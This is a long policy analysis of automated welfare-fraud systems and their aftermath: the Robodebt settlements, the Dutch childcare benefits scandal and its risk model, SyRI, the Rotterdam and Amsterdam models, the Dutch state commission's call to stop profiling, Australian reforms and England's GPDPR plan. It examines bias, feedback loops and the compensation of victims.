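Morrison apologised for the scheme as prime minister in June 2020, as APRA notes, but rejected Holmes's criticism of him when her report came out in 2023. He had told her that officials described averaging to him as an established practice, and that he relied on the Cabinet submission's statement about legislation. She rejected the first claim as untrue. She accepted that the submission's statement could reflect a department's legal advice, but held that he should have asked why it contradicted what he had read a month earlier.

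### Two settlements

Recipients had started a class action on the day Robert announced the end of averaging. In 2020 the government promised to refund what it had collected and cancel the unpaid debts, so the case was then largely about interest. In June 2021 Murphy approved a settlement of $112 million, including legal costs. According to Money magazine's *What you need to know about the Robodebt report*, 54 per cent of recipients got less than $300 each, and a quarter got less than $50.

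Murphy saw little evidence at that time that ministers or officials had known the scheme was unlawful. He wrote that one should usually choose "a stuff up" over a conspiracy as the explanation. The Royal Commission then published thousands of documents, many of which the recipients' lawyers had never seen. Two members of the class applied to appeal against the settlement so that they could add a claim of misfeasance in public office. That claim requires proof that an official knew an act was unlawful, or was recklessly indifferent to whether it was, and also that the official knew it would probably cause harm or did not care.

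The parties reached a new settlement before the appeal was heard, and the judge, Beach (2026), approved it on 23 June 2026 in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*. The government will pay $475 million in compensation and up to $73.5 million for legal and administrative costs, in addition to the earlier $112 million. The new payments could total $548.5 million, nearly the scheme's net cost as Holmes calculated it three years earlier. Beach called Robodebt "a fiasco in public administration", but because the case settled, no court has ruled on whether any official committed misfeasance.

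People who repaid an unlawful debt can take a fixed $1,750 without proving any loss. Those who repaid nothing can get $1,000 if they show the demand harmed them. Anyone with a larger claim can ask for an individual assessment, with up to $50,000 for psychiatric illness. The settlement also covers people who became mentally ill after someone close to them died, if a Robodebt contributed to the death. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* gives October 2026 to March 2027 as the expected dates for fixed payments. The first payments for individually assessed claims should follow in mid-2028, 13 years after the scheme began.

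## The Dutch childcare benefits scandal and its risk model, 2005 to 2026

Robodebt billed many Australians for money they did not owe. In the Dutch case, parents who received childcare benefits had often made a small mistake, and the tax authority took back far more than the mistake was worth. Three mechanisms harmed parents, though accounts of the affair often centre on one of them, a discriminatory algorithm. Under an all-or-nothing rule, officials reclaimed a whole benefit over a minor shortfall. A fraud team called CAF investigated childcare agencies and then the parents who used them. The algorithm was a statistical model that scored claims each month to select which ones officials would check.

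The childcare benefit dates from 2005 and goes to parents who work or study and use registered childcare. It covers a third of the cost for families with high incomes and up to 96 per cent for poor ones, according to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021). The state pays in advance, works out the final entitlement later and reclaims any excess. Honest parents could therefore end up owing the state money, and the poorest, who received the most, could owe the most.

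### The all-or-nothing rule

Parents had to pay part of the childcare bill themselves. Suppose a mother received a benefit of €12,000 for the year and had to add €1,500 of her own, but paid only €1,400:

- unpaid part of her share = €1,500 − €1,400 = €100
- proportional cut in benefit = €12,000 × (€100 ÷ €1,500) = €800
- cut under the all-or-nothing rule = €12,000

She could lose 15 times as much as under a proportional rule, and 120 times what she had failed to pay.

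Until October 2019, officials could treat a parent's whole claim as unjustified if some information was missing or the parent had not paid a small part of their share of the childcare costs. The junior finance minister responsible for benefits confirmed this in a letter to parliament and called the practice too strict in hindsight (Staatssecretaris van Financiën, 2021).

The courts could have stopped the practice, but the Council of State, the highest administrative court, kept approving it even after its disastrous consequences were known, according to Dutch News' *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives*. The Council apologised to parents in 2021. Dutch parents who appealed were likely to hear that the law left no choice, whereas Robodebt's victims in Australia could at least win their own cases, because the tribunal there had repeatedly rejected income averaging.

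Other rules made the debts harder to repay. Parents could ask for a payment plan that fitted their means, unless officials decided that the debt came from intent or gross negligence. Amnesty reports that people whom officials had labelled as fraudsters automatically fell into this category if they had received more than €10,000 in a year or had to repay more than €3,000. The mother in the example would have passed both thresholds. Officials could then have forced her to pay without considering what she had left to live on. In some cases, the tax authority also refused to join a voluntary debt settlement.

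### Investigating an agency's parents

From 2013 to 2019, the Combiteam Aanpak Facilitators (CAF) looked for people or firms that helped others misuse benefits. It searched databases for everyone connected to a suspect, often the owner of a childcare agency. The benefits office, then part of the tax authority, could check the claims of all parents who used that agency, so parents could come under suspicion before anyone had found fault with their own claims.

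Officials also searched by nationality. Amnesty, citing a 2020 investigation by the Dutch Data Protection Authority, reports that a fraud alert about 120 to 150 people with Ghanaian nationality led officials to investigate all 6,047 applicants with that nationality. Some officials called families with Caribbean roots an "Antillean nest". Staff chose these groups without using the model.

### How the model chose claims

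From April 2013 to November 2019, the benefits office ran the model every month, shortly before it paid out childcare and rent benefits. The model processed the draft decisions, compared each new or changed claim with a list of indicators, and gave it a risk score. Staff received as many of the highest-scoring claims as they had time to check, and the system approved low-scoring claims automatically. Officials decided every claim they checked, so for those claims the model only selected them for review.

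A high score did not always lead to a check. For example, the office skipped claims it had checked recently and claims with a pending objection. When it checked a new claim, the parent had to wait for any money. A parent who had reported a change kept receiving the old payment until the official finished the check, according to *Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling*, a later study by the benefits office.

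Data analysts and enforcement staff chose the indicators from experience, including income, the number of childcare hours and the distance from home to the nursery. The model then selected the indicators and thresholds that best separated correct from incorrect claims in its examples. It also combined indicators. For example, it linked the number of residents at an address to the number of children, because two residents might be a mother and her child or two adults without a child, and the second would be odd in a childcare claim.

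Nobody tested beforehand whether an indicator was related to the cause of mistakes. For rent benefit, one indicator was whether the rent was divisible by ten. *Analyse risicoclassificatiemodel Toeslagen*, the finance ministry's 2022 analysis of the model, says staff "probably" saw a round number as a sign that the tenant had not copied the figure from the contract. The ministry evidently had no record of why staff had chosen the indicator.

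Amnesty found that the officials who received high-scoring claims did not know why they had scored highly. They could not clear a claim by checking the suspicious detail, so they had to look for anything that might be wrong. Under the all-or-nothing rule, almost any fault they found could be expensive for the parent.

### How checks trained the model

The model's first training examples came from fraud signals that officials had already checked and corrected. Staff later made regular additions of correct and incorrect claims, including the results of their own checks. They also kept a watchlist of people whose every claim or change went to an official for checking, and used the results to train the model.

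This could have made the model's risk scores appear to confirm themselves. Suppose equal numbers of lone parents and couples claim the benefit, and one in five claims from each group contains a mistake. Officials check 400 claims from lone parents and 100 from couples, and find 80 and 20 mistakes. If the analysts count every unchecked claim as correct, lone parents seem to make four times as many mistakes as couples. The model then gives lone parents higher risk scores, and officials check even more of their claims the next month.

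The ministry did not explain in its letters how analysts treated unchecked claims. If analysts excluded those claims, the error rate in this example would be 20 per cent for both groups and the loop would not start. But the training data would still be distorted in another way, because officials who followed the all-or-nothing rule decided which claims were incorrect. The data could label the claim of a mother who was €100 short as incorrect, just like the claim of someone who had invented a child. Parents with little money are more likely to fall behind with a bill, so the model probably learned to associate signs of poverty with incorrect claims.

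A monthly check of randomly chosen claims would have given the analysts an unbiased estimate of each group's error rate. The ministry's analysis recommends random samples and control groups for future models.

### Whom it selected

From 2014 to 2019 officials made about 92,000 checks on claims the model had selected, and about 26,000 of those checks concerned childcare. The ministry could not recover the scores for 2013 and 2014, so its comparison of selected parents with all recipients starts in 2015.

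| Childcare benefit, 2015 to 2019 | Selected parents | All recipients |
|---|---|---|
| Without Dutch nationality | 21% | 4% |
| Applicant's average yearly income | €14,948 | €38,485 |
| With a partner | 23% | 86% |
| Monthly working hours needed to justify the childcare | 147 | 57 |

These figures make it possible to compare how often the model selected each group. If it had not used nationality or anything connected with it, each group's share of the selected parents would have roughly matched its share of all recipients.

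- parents without Dutch nationality: 21 ÷ 4 = 5.25
- Dutch parents: 79 ÷ 96 = 0.82
- ratio of selection rates = 5.25 ÷ 0.82 = 6.4

A parent without Dutch nationality was about 6.4 times as likely as a Dutch parent to be selected. Because the ministry rounded its percentages, the true ratio could be anywhere from about 5.5 to 7.5. It is also not adjusted for any other factor. Parents without a partner were about 21 times as likely to be selected as those with one, so much of the gap between nationalities could reflect differences in family type and income, but nobody has separated these effects.

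The ministry argues that poor families receive the largest benefits and so run the greatest risk of a large reclaim, which partly explains the pattern. This argument is reasonable for income, but it does not justify using nationality, which was a separate indicator. Another indicator was the age of a person's citizen service number, the identifier used by Dutch authorities. These numbers had a median age of two years among selected parents and 28 years among all recipients. According to the model's own privacy assessment, this indicator was meant to show how long someone had been in the country. Removing the nationality indicator would therefore have left a fairly good substitute for it.

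### Discrimination and the human decision

In July 2020 the Data Protection Authority ruled that using nationality in the model was unlawful and discriminatory, and it fined the finance minister in December 2021. Amnesty goes further and calls the practice racial profiling. It argues that nationality is an element of ethnicity in international law, and that the tax authority had no objective reason for using it to pick out suspects.

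The government replied that the model recorded only whether someone was a Dutch citizen, and that this did not make nationality a risk factor. Amnesty rightly dismisses this argument. The government also pointed out that the regulator had not found that officials stopped benefits because of nationality. In every account of the model, the ministry has stressed that staff made the decisions on the claims the model selected.

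Selecting people for checks can be discriminatory even if officials then handle every case fairly. Police who stop foreign drivers six times as often as others are discriminating, even if they treat everyone the same at the roadside. A parent selected by the model might have to wait for her money and find documents, and she risked losing the whole benefit. An official could clear her only after the check had begun.

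In a second letter, the Staatssecretaris van Financiën (2022) added that nobody could be selected for nationality alone, and that a parent in the highest-risk group would probably still have been there if one indicator had been different. That would mean nationality seldom decided who was selected, but the ministry also says it cannot measure the effect of any single indicator, so it has little basis for this reassurance.

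Amnesty is less convincing when it concludes from the use of nationality and the group searches that racial prejudice motivated the tax authority. The search of all Ghanaian applicants and the remark about Antilleans suggest prejudice among fraud staff, but they are weaker evidence about the analysts, who may have tested every indicator they had and kept those that predicted errors. The model also treated German and Ghanaian nationality alike. Discrimination by nationality is well established, but the charge of racial profiling depends on accepting Amnesty's broader definition, which does not require intent.

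### The scores that reached fraud investigations

In December 2021 the junior minister told parliament that CAF investigations had not used the model. Four months later, after questions from the media, the ministry found that statement was wrong. A screening team in the benefits office had added risk scores to its assessments of suspected fraud and could pass them to staff working on CAF cases. The 2022 letter called this worrying and concluded that the office should not have used the model in this form.

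The accounting firm PwC then looked for the consequences, and the Staatssecretaris van Financiën (2023) summarised its findings for parliament. Risk scores had helped to start or shape six CAF cases that went ahead. One covered 41 people, 15 of whom lost at least one benefit, and two others covered 130 people between them. The records are inconsistent about how many people the other three affected. All six cases belonged to the benefits office, not to the tax authority's national CAF team, although they carried the CAF label.

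The surviving records therefore show a link, but a fairly small one. PwC could not trace every use of the scores, because staff had also shared them on request without recording it. The office also used the scores to suggest addresses for joint inspections with other agencies. It chose 107 addresses partly because of their scores, and people at 11 of them later had a benefit changed.

### Two inquiries and a resignation

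According to Amnesty, the public learned of the scandal in 2018. Four advisory bodies had already warned in 2016 and 2017 that the benefits system could quickly put people in serious financial trouble, and in August 2017 the National Ombudsman criticised the harsh treatment of 232 families. A parliamentary committee began work in July 2020. Its report that December, *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice"), established what had happened to the parents, and the whole cabinet resigned in January 2021.

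By the time the government resigned in January 2021, officials had given up the most harmful practices. They had relaxed the all-or-nothing rule in late 2019. In July 2020 they permanently shut down the risk model because it did not comply with data protection law, five months after a Dutch court banned SyRI, another system for scoring fraud risk. Public anger forced ministers out, but only after the model had been shut down. Parents also knew very little about the model. The government did not publish how it worked until November 2021, although the regulator's finding on nationality was public before then. Most parents had objected to the state calling them fraudsters and refusing to explain why.

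A second committee, the Parliamentary committee of inquiry into Fraud Policy and Public Service, investigated how this happened and held 40 public hearings in the autumn of 2023. *Blind voor mens en recht* ("Blind to people and justice", 2024), its report, blames the government, parliament and the courts. Lawmakers had passed bad laws and failed to repair them, officials had treated mistakes as fraud, and judges had not protected people. Fraud teams had to show that the money they recovered covered their costs, which gave them a reason to find fraud where there was none.

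The committee also blamed the press. In 2013 newspapers reported that Bulgarian gangs were bringing people to the Netherlands to claim benefits, and the committee found that journalists had copied one another and exaggerated the problem. MPs then demanded tougher action. The office introduced its model the same year, and the government listed the model among its measures against organised benefit fraud. The committee found that the office had not corrected for statistical bias in the model and had confused the risk of a mistake with the risk of fraud.

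The committee of MPs deserves some credit for blaming parliament, but it spread responsibility so widely that it is hard to tell which failure mattered most. The courts' failure is a strong candidate, because a single Council of State ruling that repayment demands had to be proportionate could have protected parents regardless of how officials had selected them.

Tens of thousands of parents were falsely accused of fraud. According to the House of Representatives' *Parliamentary committee of inquiry into Fraud Policy and Public Service Provision*, the committee's chair, Michiel van Nispen, spoke of letters that demanded €125,000 within a short time. Families lost their homes, and marriages broke up. Social workers took more than 1,600 children of affected parents into care. That figure does not show how many would have stayed at home without the scandal. Parents were counting on a promised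 review of every case to find out, but in September 2026 EenVandaag's *Woede bij ouders en kinderen toeslagenaffaire* (2026) reported that the review would not go ahead for the time being. EenVandaag interviewed a family whose two daughters, aged 12 and 13, had only recently come home from foster care.

### Compensation in 2026

In December 2020 the government promised at least €30,000 to every parent it had wrongly accused. More than 69,000 people applied, and officials had assessed all the applications by the end of 2025, according to a February 2026 letter to the Dutch parliament. About 60 per cent of the parents they recognised as victims received exactly €30,000. The average payment was about €40,400 and the total was just over €1.7 billion, according to official answers reproduced on berthub.eu.

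The whole recovery operation had cost about €6.9 billion by then, according to figures from the Dutch senate (Eerste Kamer, 2026). The basic payments therefore account for only a quarter of the cost. Besides administration, the rest pays for further damages and help for families, according to the official progress report, *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen* (2026).

Parents with larger losses can claim more through the ministry's website or through SGH, a foundation set up by Princess Laurentien. Four in five choose the foundation, although it takes about three times as long to make an offer. They would probably rather tell their story to a foundation than fill in another form for the ministry that had accused them. In September 2026, SGH was settling around 300 claims a month and needed to reach at least 675 for the government to meet its end-of-2027 target, according to Dagblad010's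 *Vertraging dreigt bij toeslagenherstel, Palmen grijpt weer in* (2026).

The government may also have compensated many people it never harmed. Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026) reports on an investigation by the newspaper NRC. Seven people close to the assessments told NRC that officials had wrongly recognised at least 20,000 parents as victims. At €30,000 each, their compensation would be at least €600 million. Senior officials and politicians had ignored internal warnings, and the extra cases delayed help for real victims. The ministry will not reclaim the money, and few politicians would want to send these parents another demand for repayment.

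The rules for redress are still changing. In October 2026 the cabinet sent parliament a bill to clarify the steps and deadlines for support from local councils, and to give parents abroad the same terms as those in the Netherlands (Enneking, 2026, *Kabinet wil regels hersteloperatie toeslagenaffaire verduidelijken*). On 25 November a court in The Hague held the state liable for harm to a victim's children. A week later, three MPs questioned the government about the ruling (van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti, 2026, *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag*). The ruling could be expensive, as Amnesty cites a figure of about 70,000 children in the government's 2021 payment scheme.

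### How much harm came from the algorithm

The benefits office's study found that about 5,500 of the more than 80,000 people whose childcare or rent claims the model selected are recognised victims of the scandal. The compensation figures imply about 42,000 recognised victims in all (€1.7 billion ÷ €40,400), so the model had selected about one in eight of them. The share rises to a quarter if NRC is right about the 20,000 parents and none of them is among the 5,500. Even then, most victims came to officials' attention in some other way, and the harm to those the model selected may have come from another check.

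The office also compared how officials treated people the model selected with how they treated others. It took 600 childcare claims that the model had selected and 600 that staff had checked only because the benefit was large. In each group, the office had picked 100 claims because the parents were recognised victims. Of the other 500, 146 in the model's group came from recognised victims, against 145 in the other group. The office found no sign that officials had been harsher to people the model selected. Officials were somewhat more likely to mark these people for checks on every future claim, but seldom asked them for new evidence as a result.

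The benefits office was investigating itself in this study, although two outside professors reviewed the design and results. The study also compared one harsh procedure with another. Among the 600 childcare claims from the model, 221 parents did not fully answer a letter asking for information. Only 71 of them received the reminder that the law required before the office could stop a benefit. In the comparison group, 14 of 197 such parents received it. The study also left out the label for intent or gross negligence, which applied to 3,085 of the 26,000 childcare claims the model had selected. The ministry does not know whether the checks led to those labels.

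Officials cut or stopped the benefit in 60 to 70 per cent of selected claims, but this does not show that the model was good at finding errors. There is no random sample to compare the figure with, and it includes errors that only a very strict reading of the rules would count.

The model probably had more effect on which parents were harmed than on how many. The number of checks depended on how many staff were available, and without the model those staff would have checked other claims, perhaps the largest ones. With it, they concentrated on poor parents, single parents and parents without Dutch nationality. Under a proportional rule, the mother who was €100 short would have waited for her money and lost €800 if the model had selected her. Under the all-or-nothing rule, she could lose €12,000 even if an official had picked her file at random.

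Amnesty calls the model a "small but important" part of the scandal. The discrimination was still wrong in itself, including when parents' claims turned out to be correct. Amnesty asked the government to compensate people for it, but the benefits office's study left open whether they should be compensated for having been selected.

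## Court rulings, new rules and second attempts since 2020

Besides the benefits office's model, Dutch authorities had a second system for finding fraud, System Risk Indication (SyRI), which many public bodies could use. OpenGlobalRights' *Hollow rights victories?* describes how they pooled data on people's employment, benefits and taxes, among other things, and used an algorithm to pick out individuals for investigation. For example, it might flag a woman because one agency paid her unemployment benefit while another had a record of her wages. The authorities ran SyRI only in neighbourhoods with many poor households, so it would not flag someone in a wealthy suburb who broke the same rule.

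In February 2020 the District Court of The Hague struck down the legislation behind SyRI because it violated the right to respect for private and family life. The judges accepted that the state could use new technology against benefit fraud. But the government had kept the risk model and its indicators secret, so neither residents nor the court could check whether the intrusion was justified. The court also saw a risk of "links based on bias, such as a lower socio-economic status". It did not find that SyRI had discriminated, which would have been hard to establish without seeing the model.

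Because the court objected to SyRI's secrecy and weak safeguards, the government could still try again with a better-drafted law. Parliament has since passed one that lets the tax authority, the police and local councils link and analyse data about citizens on a large scale. Critics called the bill "Super-SyRI". The data protection authority wanted judges to review this data sharing and profiling, according to *Principes voor profilering* (2026), a report by the Dutch state commission against discrimination and racism. The final law instead tells the authorities to check for themselves that their profiling is legal, which does little to answer the court's objection that nobody outside the government could examine SyRI.

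### A voluntary register

The government's main remedy for secrecy is a public register of the algorithms that public bodies use. Shortly after the cabinet resigned in 2021, OpenGlobalRights reported that the government would soon make the register mandatory. Five years later, registration was still voluntary, and public bodies decided for themselves how risky their systems were.

In March 2026 the register listed 1,392 algorithms. Their owners had classed 38 of them, less than 3 per cent, as high-risk under the EU's AI Act, a category that includes systems governing access to benefits. In 2025 the foundation Algorithm Audit found 13 out of 370 and disputed the government's ratings of the rest. Many of the entries concern harmless jobs such as sorting email or removing names from documents, so the low share doesn't prove evasion. But the register was meant to show people the systems that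 affect their lives, and many municipalities had not registered any algorithms.

The national audit office pointed out in 2024 that public bodies have a reason to rate their systems as low-risk, because low-risk systems have fewer conditions to meet. Early in 2026 the data protection authority warned that some public bodies were misclassifying algorithms to avoid the transparency rules. The ministries have made some progress. Several had sent parliament their plans for registering "impactful" algorithms, according to a letter to the Tweede Kamer (2025), the Dutch House of Representatives. Local government is further behind. Gemeente.nu's *Algoritmekader vaak papieren werkelijkheid, ingekochte algoritmes blinde vlek* (2026) reported in October that register entries were incomplete, that the government's guidance on algorithms was often unknown or too complex, and that councils overlooked algorithms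 bought from suppliers.

A complete register might have exposed the childcare benefits model years earlier, because a regulator or journalist could have seen nationality among its indicators, but a parent could not have learned from it why officials had picked her claim. The register also depends on someone checking the entries, and the data protection authority will have less money. *Bezuiniging op AP verzwakt privacytoezicht* (Monterie, 2026) reports that the authority's 2027 budget is €56.8 million, a cut of €3.1 million, or about 5 per cent.

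The Dutch probation service used an algorithm called OxRec about 44,000 times a year to estimate whether people would reoffend. In February 2026 the justice inspectorate reported faulty software, wrong numbers, badly outdated data, and a model developed for a different group of people. It also found indicators that could stand in for a migration background and concluded that discrimination law prohibited the algorithm. The probation service stopped using it at once. In 2020 the service had received warnings about possible discrimination but had taken no concrete measures. The inspectors achieved more than the earlier critics because they could examine the system itself and test it against the law.

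### Rotterdam's 315 inputs

Outsiders know most about Rotterdam's welfare fraud model because the city shared both the code and the finished model. Lighthouse Reports, an organisation of investigative journalists, contacted dozens of cities, and only Rotterdam provided both. The city refused to release the training data on privacy grounds, but accidentally disclosed it in the charts it sent instead.

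From 2017 to 2021, a model that Rotterdam built with the consultancy Accenture gave each of the city's roughly 30,000 welfare recipients a score between 0 and 1. The score was based on 315 inputs, including age, gender, neighbourhood, command of Dutch and caseworkers' comments on a person's appearance. The model added up the results of 500 decision trees, each with up to nine questions, such as whether the person was a woman. Each tree was built to correct the errors of the earlier ones.

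Officials ranked everyone by score and referred people in the top tenth for investigation. They selected about 1,000 people a year on average, a third of the top tenth, so they probably worked down the list until they ran out of staff. Some recipients had to send in bank statements. Investigators visited others at home and reportedly counted toothbrushes to see how many people lived there.

The model had learned from people the city had already investigated, and it treated an honest mistake as the same thing as deliberate fraud. The journalists tested whether it scored some groups higher than others, using two definitions of fairness. If *d* = 1 means that the model rates a person as high-risk, *G* is the person's group and *C* stands for all other characteristics, the definitions are:

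- statistical parity: P(*d* = 1 | *G* = woman) = P(*d* = 1 | *G* = man)
- controlled statistical parity: P(*d* = 1 | *G* = woman, *C* = *c*) = P(*d* = 1 | *G* = man, *C* = *c*)

The first requires the model to label equal shares of women and men as high-risk. A model can fail this test without using gender, for instance if it penalises single parents and most single parents are women. The second compares people who are alike in everything except gender. For this test, the journalists made two copies of the data, listed everyone as a man in one and as a woman in the other, and scored both.

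The model rated parents, young people, women, people with money problems and people who spoke poor Dutch as higher risks. The journalists could not tell whether these groups broke the rules more often, because the city did not give them investigation results broken down by group. They also had to test the model on its training data, which did not represent welfare recipients as a whole. Their work is therefore strong evidence of what raised a person's score, but weaker evidence of how many people in each group the city wrongly suspected.

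Rotterdam's own evaluation found the model 50 per cent better at finding fraud than random selection. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethicist who reviewed the performance curve for the journalists, called it "essentially random guessing". These judgements are closer than they sound. Suppose 200 of 1,000 recipients have something wrong with their claim, and the city investigates 100 people:

- random selection finds 20 faulty claims and bothers 80 people whose claims are correct
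- a model that is 50 per cent better finds 30 and bothers 70

The model is a real improvement, but it still misses 170 of the 200 faulty claims, and most of the people it selects have done nothing wrong. That is a small benefit for processing 315 facts about each person, including remarks about their looks, though a city that cared only about the number of errors found might accept it.

Rotterdam suspended the model in 2021 and later said that its own assessments had found bias it could not remove. The code included a test for over-represented groups from the start, but the city confirmed that nobody had used it.

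### Amsterdam's attempt at a fair model

Amsterdam tried to avoid these mistakes with a model called Smart Check. Guo, Geiger and Braun followed the project for MIT Technology Review in *Inside Amsterdam's high-stakes experiment to create fair welfare AI* (2025). Smart Check would look only at new welfare applications and flag those that an official should investigate. It used 15 characteristics, such as an applicant's assets and earlier benefit claims. The city left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid substitutes for them such as postcodes. It also chose a type of model that shows how much each characteristic adds to a score, so that staff could see why an application had been flagged.

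Amsterdam had outside experts review the project and tested the model for bias before using it. The first version wrongly flagged applicants with a migration background more often than others, though it had no direct information about their origins. The developers reweighted the training data, and most of the gap disappeared.

The city also consulted its Participation Council, an advisory body that includes welfare recipients and their advocates. The council opposed the model because its members feared discrimination and objected to the project's basic idea of treating people who ask for help as possible cheats. The developers could adjust the model to reduce a difference in error rates, but no adjustment could meet the second objection.

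In 2023 Amsterdam tried Smart Check for three months on about 1,600 real applications. The model was biased again, but against different groups, now wrongly flagging Dutch nationals and women more often. It also flagged more applications than caseworkers did but was no better at finding the ones with problems. The city gave up the project that November.

The Smart Check model failed, but the trial served its purpose. The city stated its expectations in advance, measured the results on live cases, and stopped before the model became routine. The benefits office, by contrast, ran its model for more than six years. The pilot also shows that correcting a model on old cases does not guarantee fair treatment of new ones, because the next group of applicants may differ from the last. Even a fair model would have fixed only part of what went wrong in the benefits scandal, because it would have left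 the all-or-nothing rule unchanged.

### The call to stop profiling

In May 2026 the state commission, which the government had created partly because of the benefits scandal, called on public bodies to stop data-driven profiling, by which it meant selecting people by characteristics that supposedly predict fraud or crime, without any concrete suspicion against them. Its report says that current and planned uses should end, and that any agency that later wishes to resume must first show that profiling is necessary and does not discriminate. NL Times' *Commission cites discrimination risks in data-driven fraud profiling, urges a halt* (2026) describes the call less strictly, as a temporary halt until safeguards are in place.

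The commission argues that the problem extends beyond a few badly built models. Besides the risk that a model's own checks will seem to confirm its scores, it describes how checks accumulate across agencies. The models used by the tax authority, the student finance agency and the local council may all flag the same person. Each agency considers its own check proportionate, but none counts the total. The same poor families can therefore face similar checks repeatedly without any single system looking extreme.

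Its alternatives are random checks and, where possible, checks on everyone. Sennay Ghebreab, who co-chaired the inquiry into profiling, says in a University of Amsterdam interview, *Risk profiling by the government* (2026), that research finds random sampling at least as effective as profiling. Amsterdam's pilot fits this fairly well, but Rotterdam's model beat random selection, so the statement is too strong as a generalization. On Rotterdam's figures, a city would need about 1,500 random checks to find as many faulty claims as 1,000 checks chosen by the model.

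The report makes the better argument that public bodies seldom prove profiling is worthwhile, and that finding more offenders is too narrow a measure of success because enforcement is supposed to make people follow the rules. If well-off couples learn that officials look mainly at single mothers, they may take more risks themselves. Random checks give everyone the same chance of inspection, and a clerk can explain them in one sentence. An agency may reasonably accept finding somewhat fewer offenders per check in exchange for these benefits.

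Random selection would have prevented the discrimination that the regulator found in the childcare benefits model, but not the harsh repayment demands. The commission's argument is weaker where the possible offence is serious and inspectors are few, because a random search for organised crime would mostly waste their time. A draft technical standard for profiling algorithms, released for consultation in March 2026, offers a possible compromise. It would require agencies to discuss the need for a model with the people affected, test the model in practice and obtain an independent audit. Amsterdam had already done much of this voluntarily. The commission welcomed the draft but doubted that many existing systems could meet it.

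Parliament has shown little support for a halt. Erasmus Magazine's *Stop DUO-style fraud detection, advises state commission* reports that the commission repeated its advice in its final report in June. The commission also complained in that report that the government had not done enough with earlier recommendations, according to NL Times' *State commission* (2026). Tweede Kamer's *Stemmingen moties Discriminatie, racisme en mensenrechten* records that eight days later the House of Representatives rejected a motion to carry out the commission's recommendations. The House also voted against making a discrimination test compulsory for public services, but asked that as many public bodies as possible apply one.

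In July the interior minister told the Eerste Kamer, the Dutch senate, that the cabinet would answer the advice on profiling together with the final report. His October progress letter, Ministerie van BZK's *Voortgangsbrief discriminatie en racisme oktober 2026* (2026), still discussed the planning of that response.

### Australia after the Royal Commission

Australia's Royal Commission made two recommendations specifically about automated decisions. In the first, it asked the government to consider a single legal framework for automation in public services. It said people affected should have a clear way to seek review, and departments should explain on their websites, in plain language, how the process works. Departments should also make their business rules and algorithms available for independent experts to examine. In the second, the Commission asked the government to consider giving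 a new or existing body the power to audit automated systems for fairness, bias and ease of use.

These are sensible rules, but publication alone would probably not have stopped Robodebt. Critics understood income averaging by early 2017, and the scheme lasted almost three more years. An expert with access to the code would have found a division by 26 and told the government something its lawyers already knew. The recommendations that come closest to the causes of the scandal concern ordinary paperwork, as the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme set them out:

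| What went wrong | Recommended change |
|---|---|
| Cabinet did not see the legal warning | Budget proposals must state whether they need a change in the law, and must include any legal advice on that point |
| Officials left unfavourable legal advice in draft | Social Services must finalise a draft within three months or record why it did not |
| Few people saw the tribunal's rulings | The new tribunal should publish first-level decisions with important legal conclusions |
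| Officials misled the Ombudsman | Departments should have a legal duty to help his investigations, and he should keep a log of contacts |

If the first of these rules had applied in March 2015, ministers could not have approved the scheme without knowing about the legal advice, unless officials had broken that rule as well. An honest proposal would then have had to go through parliament. Such a rule makes it harder for ministers to claim later that nobody warned them, although it cannot force them to take a warning seriously.

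In their March 2026 *Statement on the NACC’s Operation Myrtleford report*, ministers Rowland, Gallagher and Plibersek said that the government had accepted all 56 of the Royal Commission's recommendations, at least in principle. The Royal Commission counts 57 but numbers only 56. The ministers' total evidently leaves out the unnumbered last one, which would stop governments from keeping a document secret merely because it had gone to Cabinet. That omission matters because the misleading proposal for Robodebt was a Cabinet document. Acceptance also means little where the Royal Commission asked the government only to "consider" something, as it did in both recommendations on automation.

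Some changes have become law. Parliament replaced the Administrative Appeals Tribunal with the Administrative Review Tribunal in October 2024 and revived the Administrative Review Council, which advises on how the whole review system is working. A privacy law passed later in 2024 will require organisations, including federal agencies, to disclose in their privacy policies which kinds of significant decisions they leave to computers, starting on 10 December 2026. A sentence in a privacy policy falls well short of the plain explanation the Royal Commission wanted, and few benefit recipients are likely to read it.

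The general framework for automation has moved more slowly. The Attorney-General's Department consulted the public on it in late 2024. In March 2026 the independent MP Kate Chaney was still calling for a law with mandatory transparency, safeguards and oversight (Chaney 2026, *NACC’s report on Robodebt is cold comfort for impacted families*). She said people were already warning about assessments for disability support and aged care. Australia has repaired parts of its system of review before settling the rules for automation. That order is defensible because the tribunal and the Ombudsman had failed to stop Robodebt, but the repairs have not yet been tested under a government that wants to keep an unlawful scheme.

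### England tries again

England's second attempt to collect family doctors' records began in May 2021, under the name General Practice Data for Planning and Research (GPDPR). NHS Digital, the successor to the body that would have run care.data, planned to take coded information from practices every day, starting on 1 July. It would not collect names, street addresses or doctors' free-text notes. Software would replace identifiers such as the NHS number with codes before the data left the practice, a step that care.data's managers had doubted was feasible. NHS Digital could turn the codes back into identifiers in certain circumstances, when it had a legal reason.

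This was better protection than in 2014, but the government again did too little to inform the public. Patients had until 23 June, about six weeks after the announcement, to stop their records from leaving the practice. This time the government did not send every household a leaflet, so people had to rely on websites, their surgeries and the news. Doctors' organisations protested that patients did not know about the plan. More than a million people opted out within two months, many after campaigners and newspapers had explained how.

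Ministers first postponed the start to September. In July they dropped the date and set conditions for going ahead. NHS Digital would have to be able to delete the records of people who opted out later, clear the backlog of objections, and run a proper information campaign. Researchers would have to analyse the data inside a secure NHS system instead of receiving copies, much as Nick Partridge had recommended in 2014. These conditions closely match the complaints about care.data. The government could have met them before it announced the collection, and would have lost far less trust by doing so.

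The Federated Data Platform, by contrast, went into use. The software brings together information a hospital already holds, such as waiting lists, operating theatre schedules and bed numbers. A manager can see, for example, that a patient due for surgery on Thursday has not had the necessary tests, and offer the slot to someone else. Each hospital has its own version, and NHS England has one for national planning. In November 2023 NHS England awarded the contract, worth up to £330 million over seven years, to a group of firms led by the American data company Palantir.

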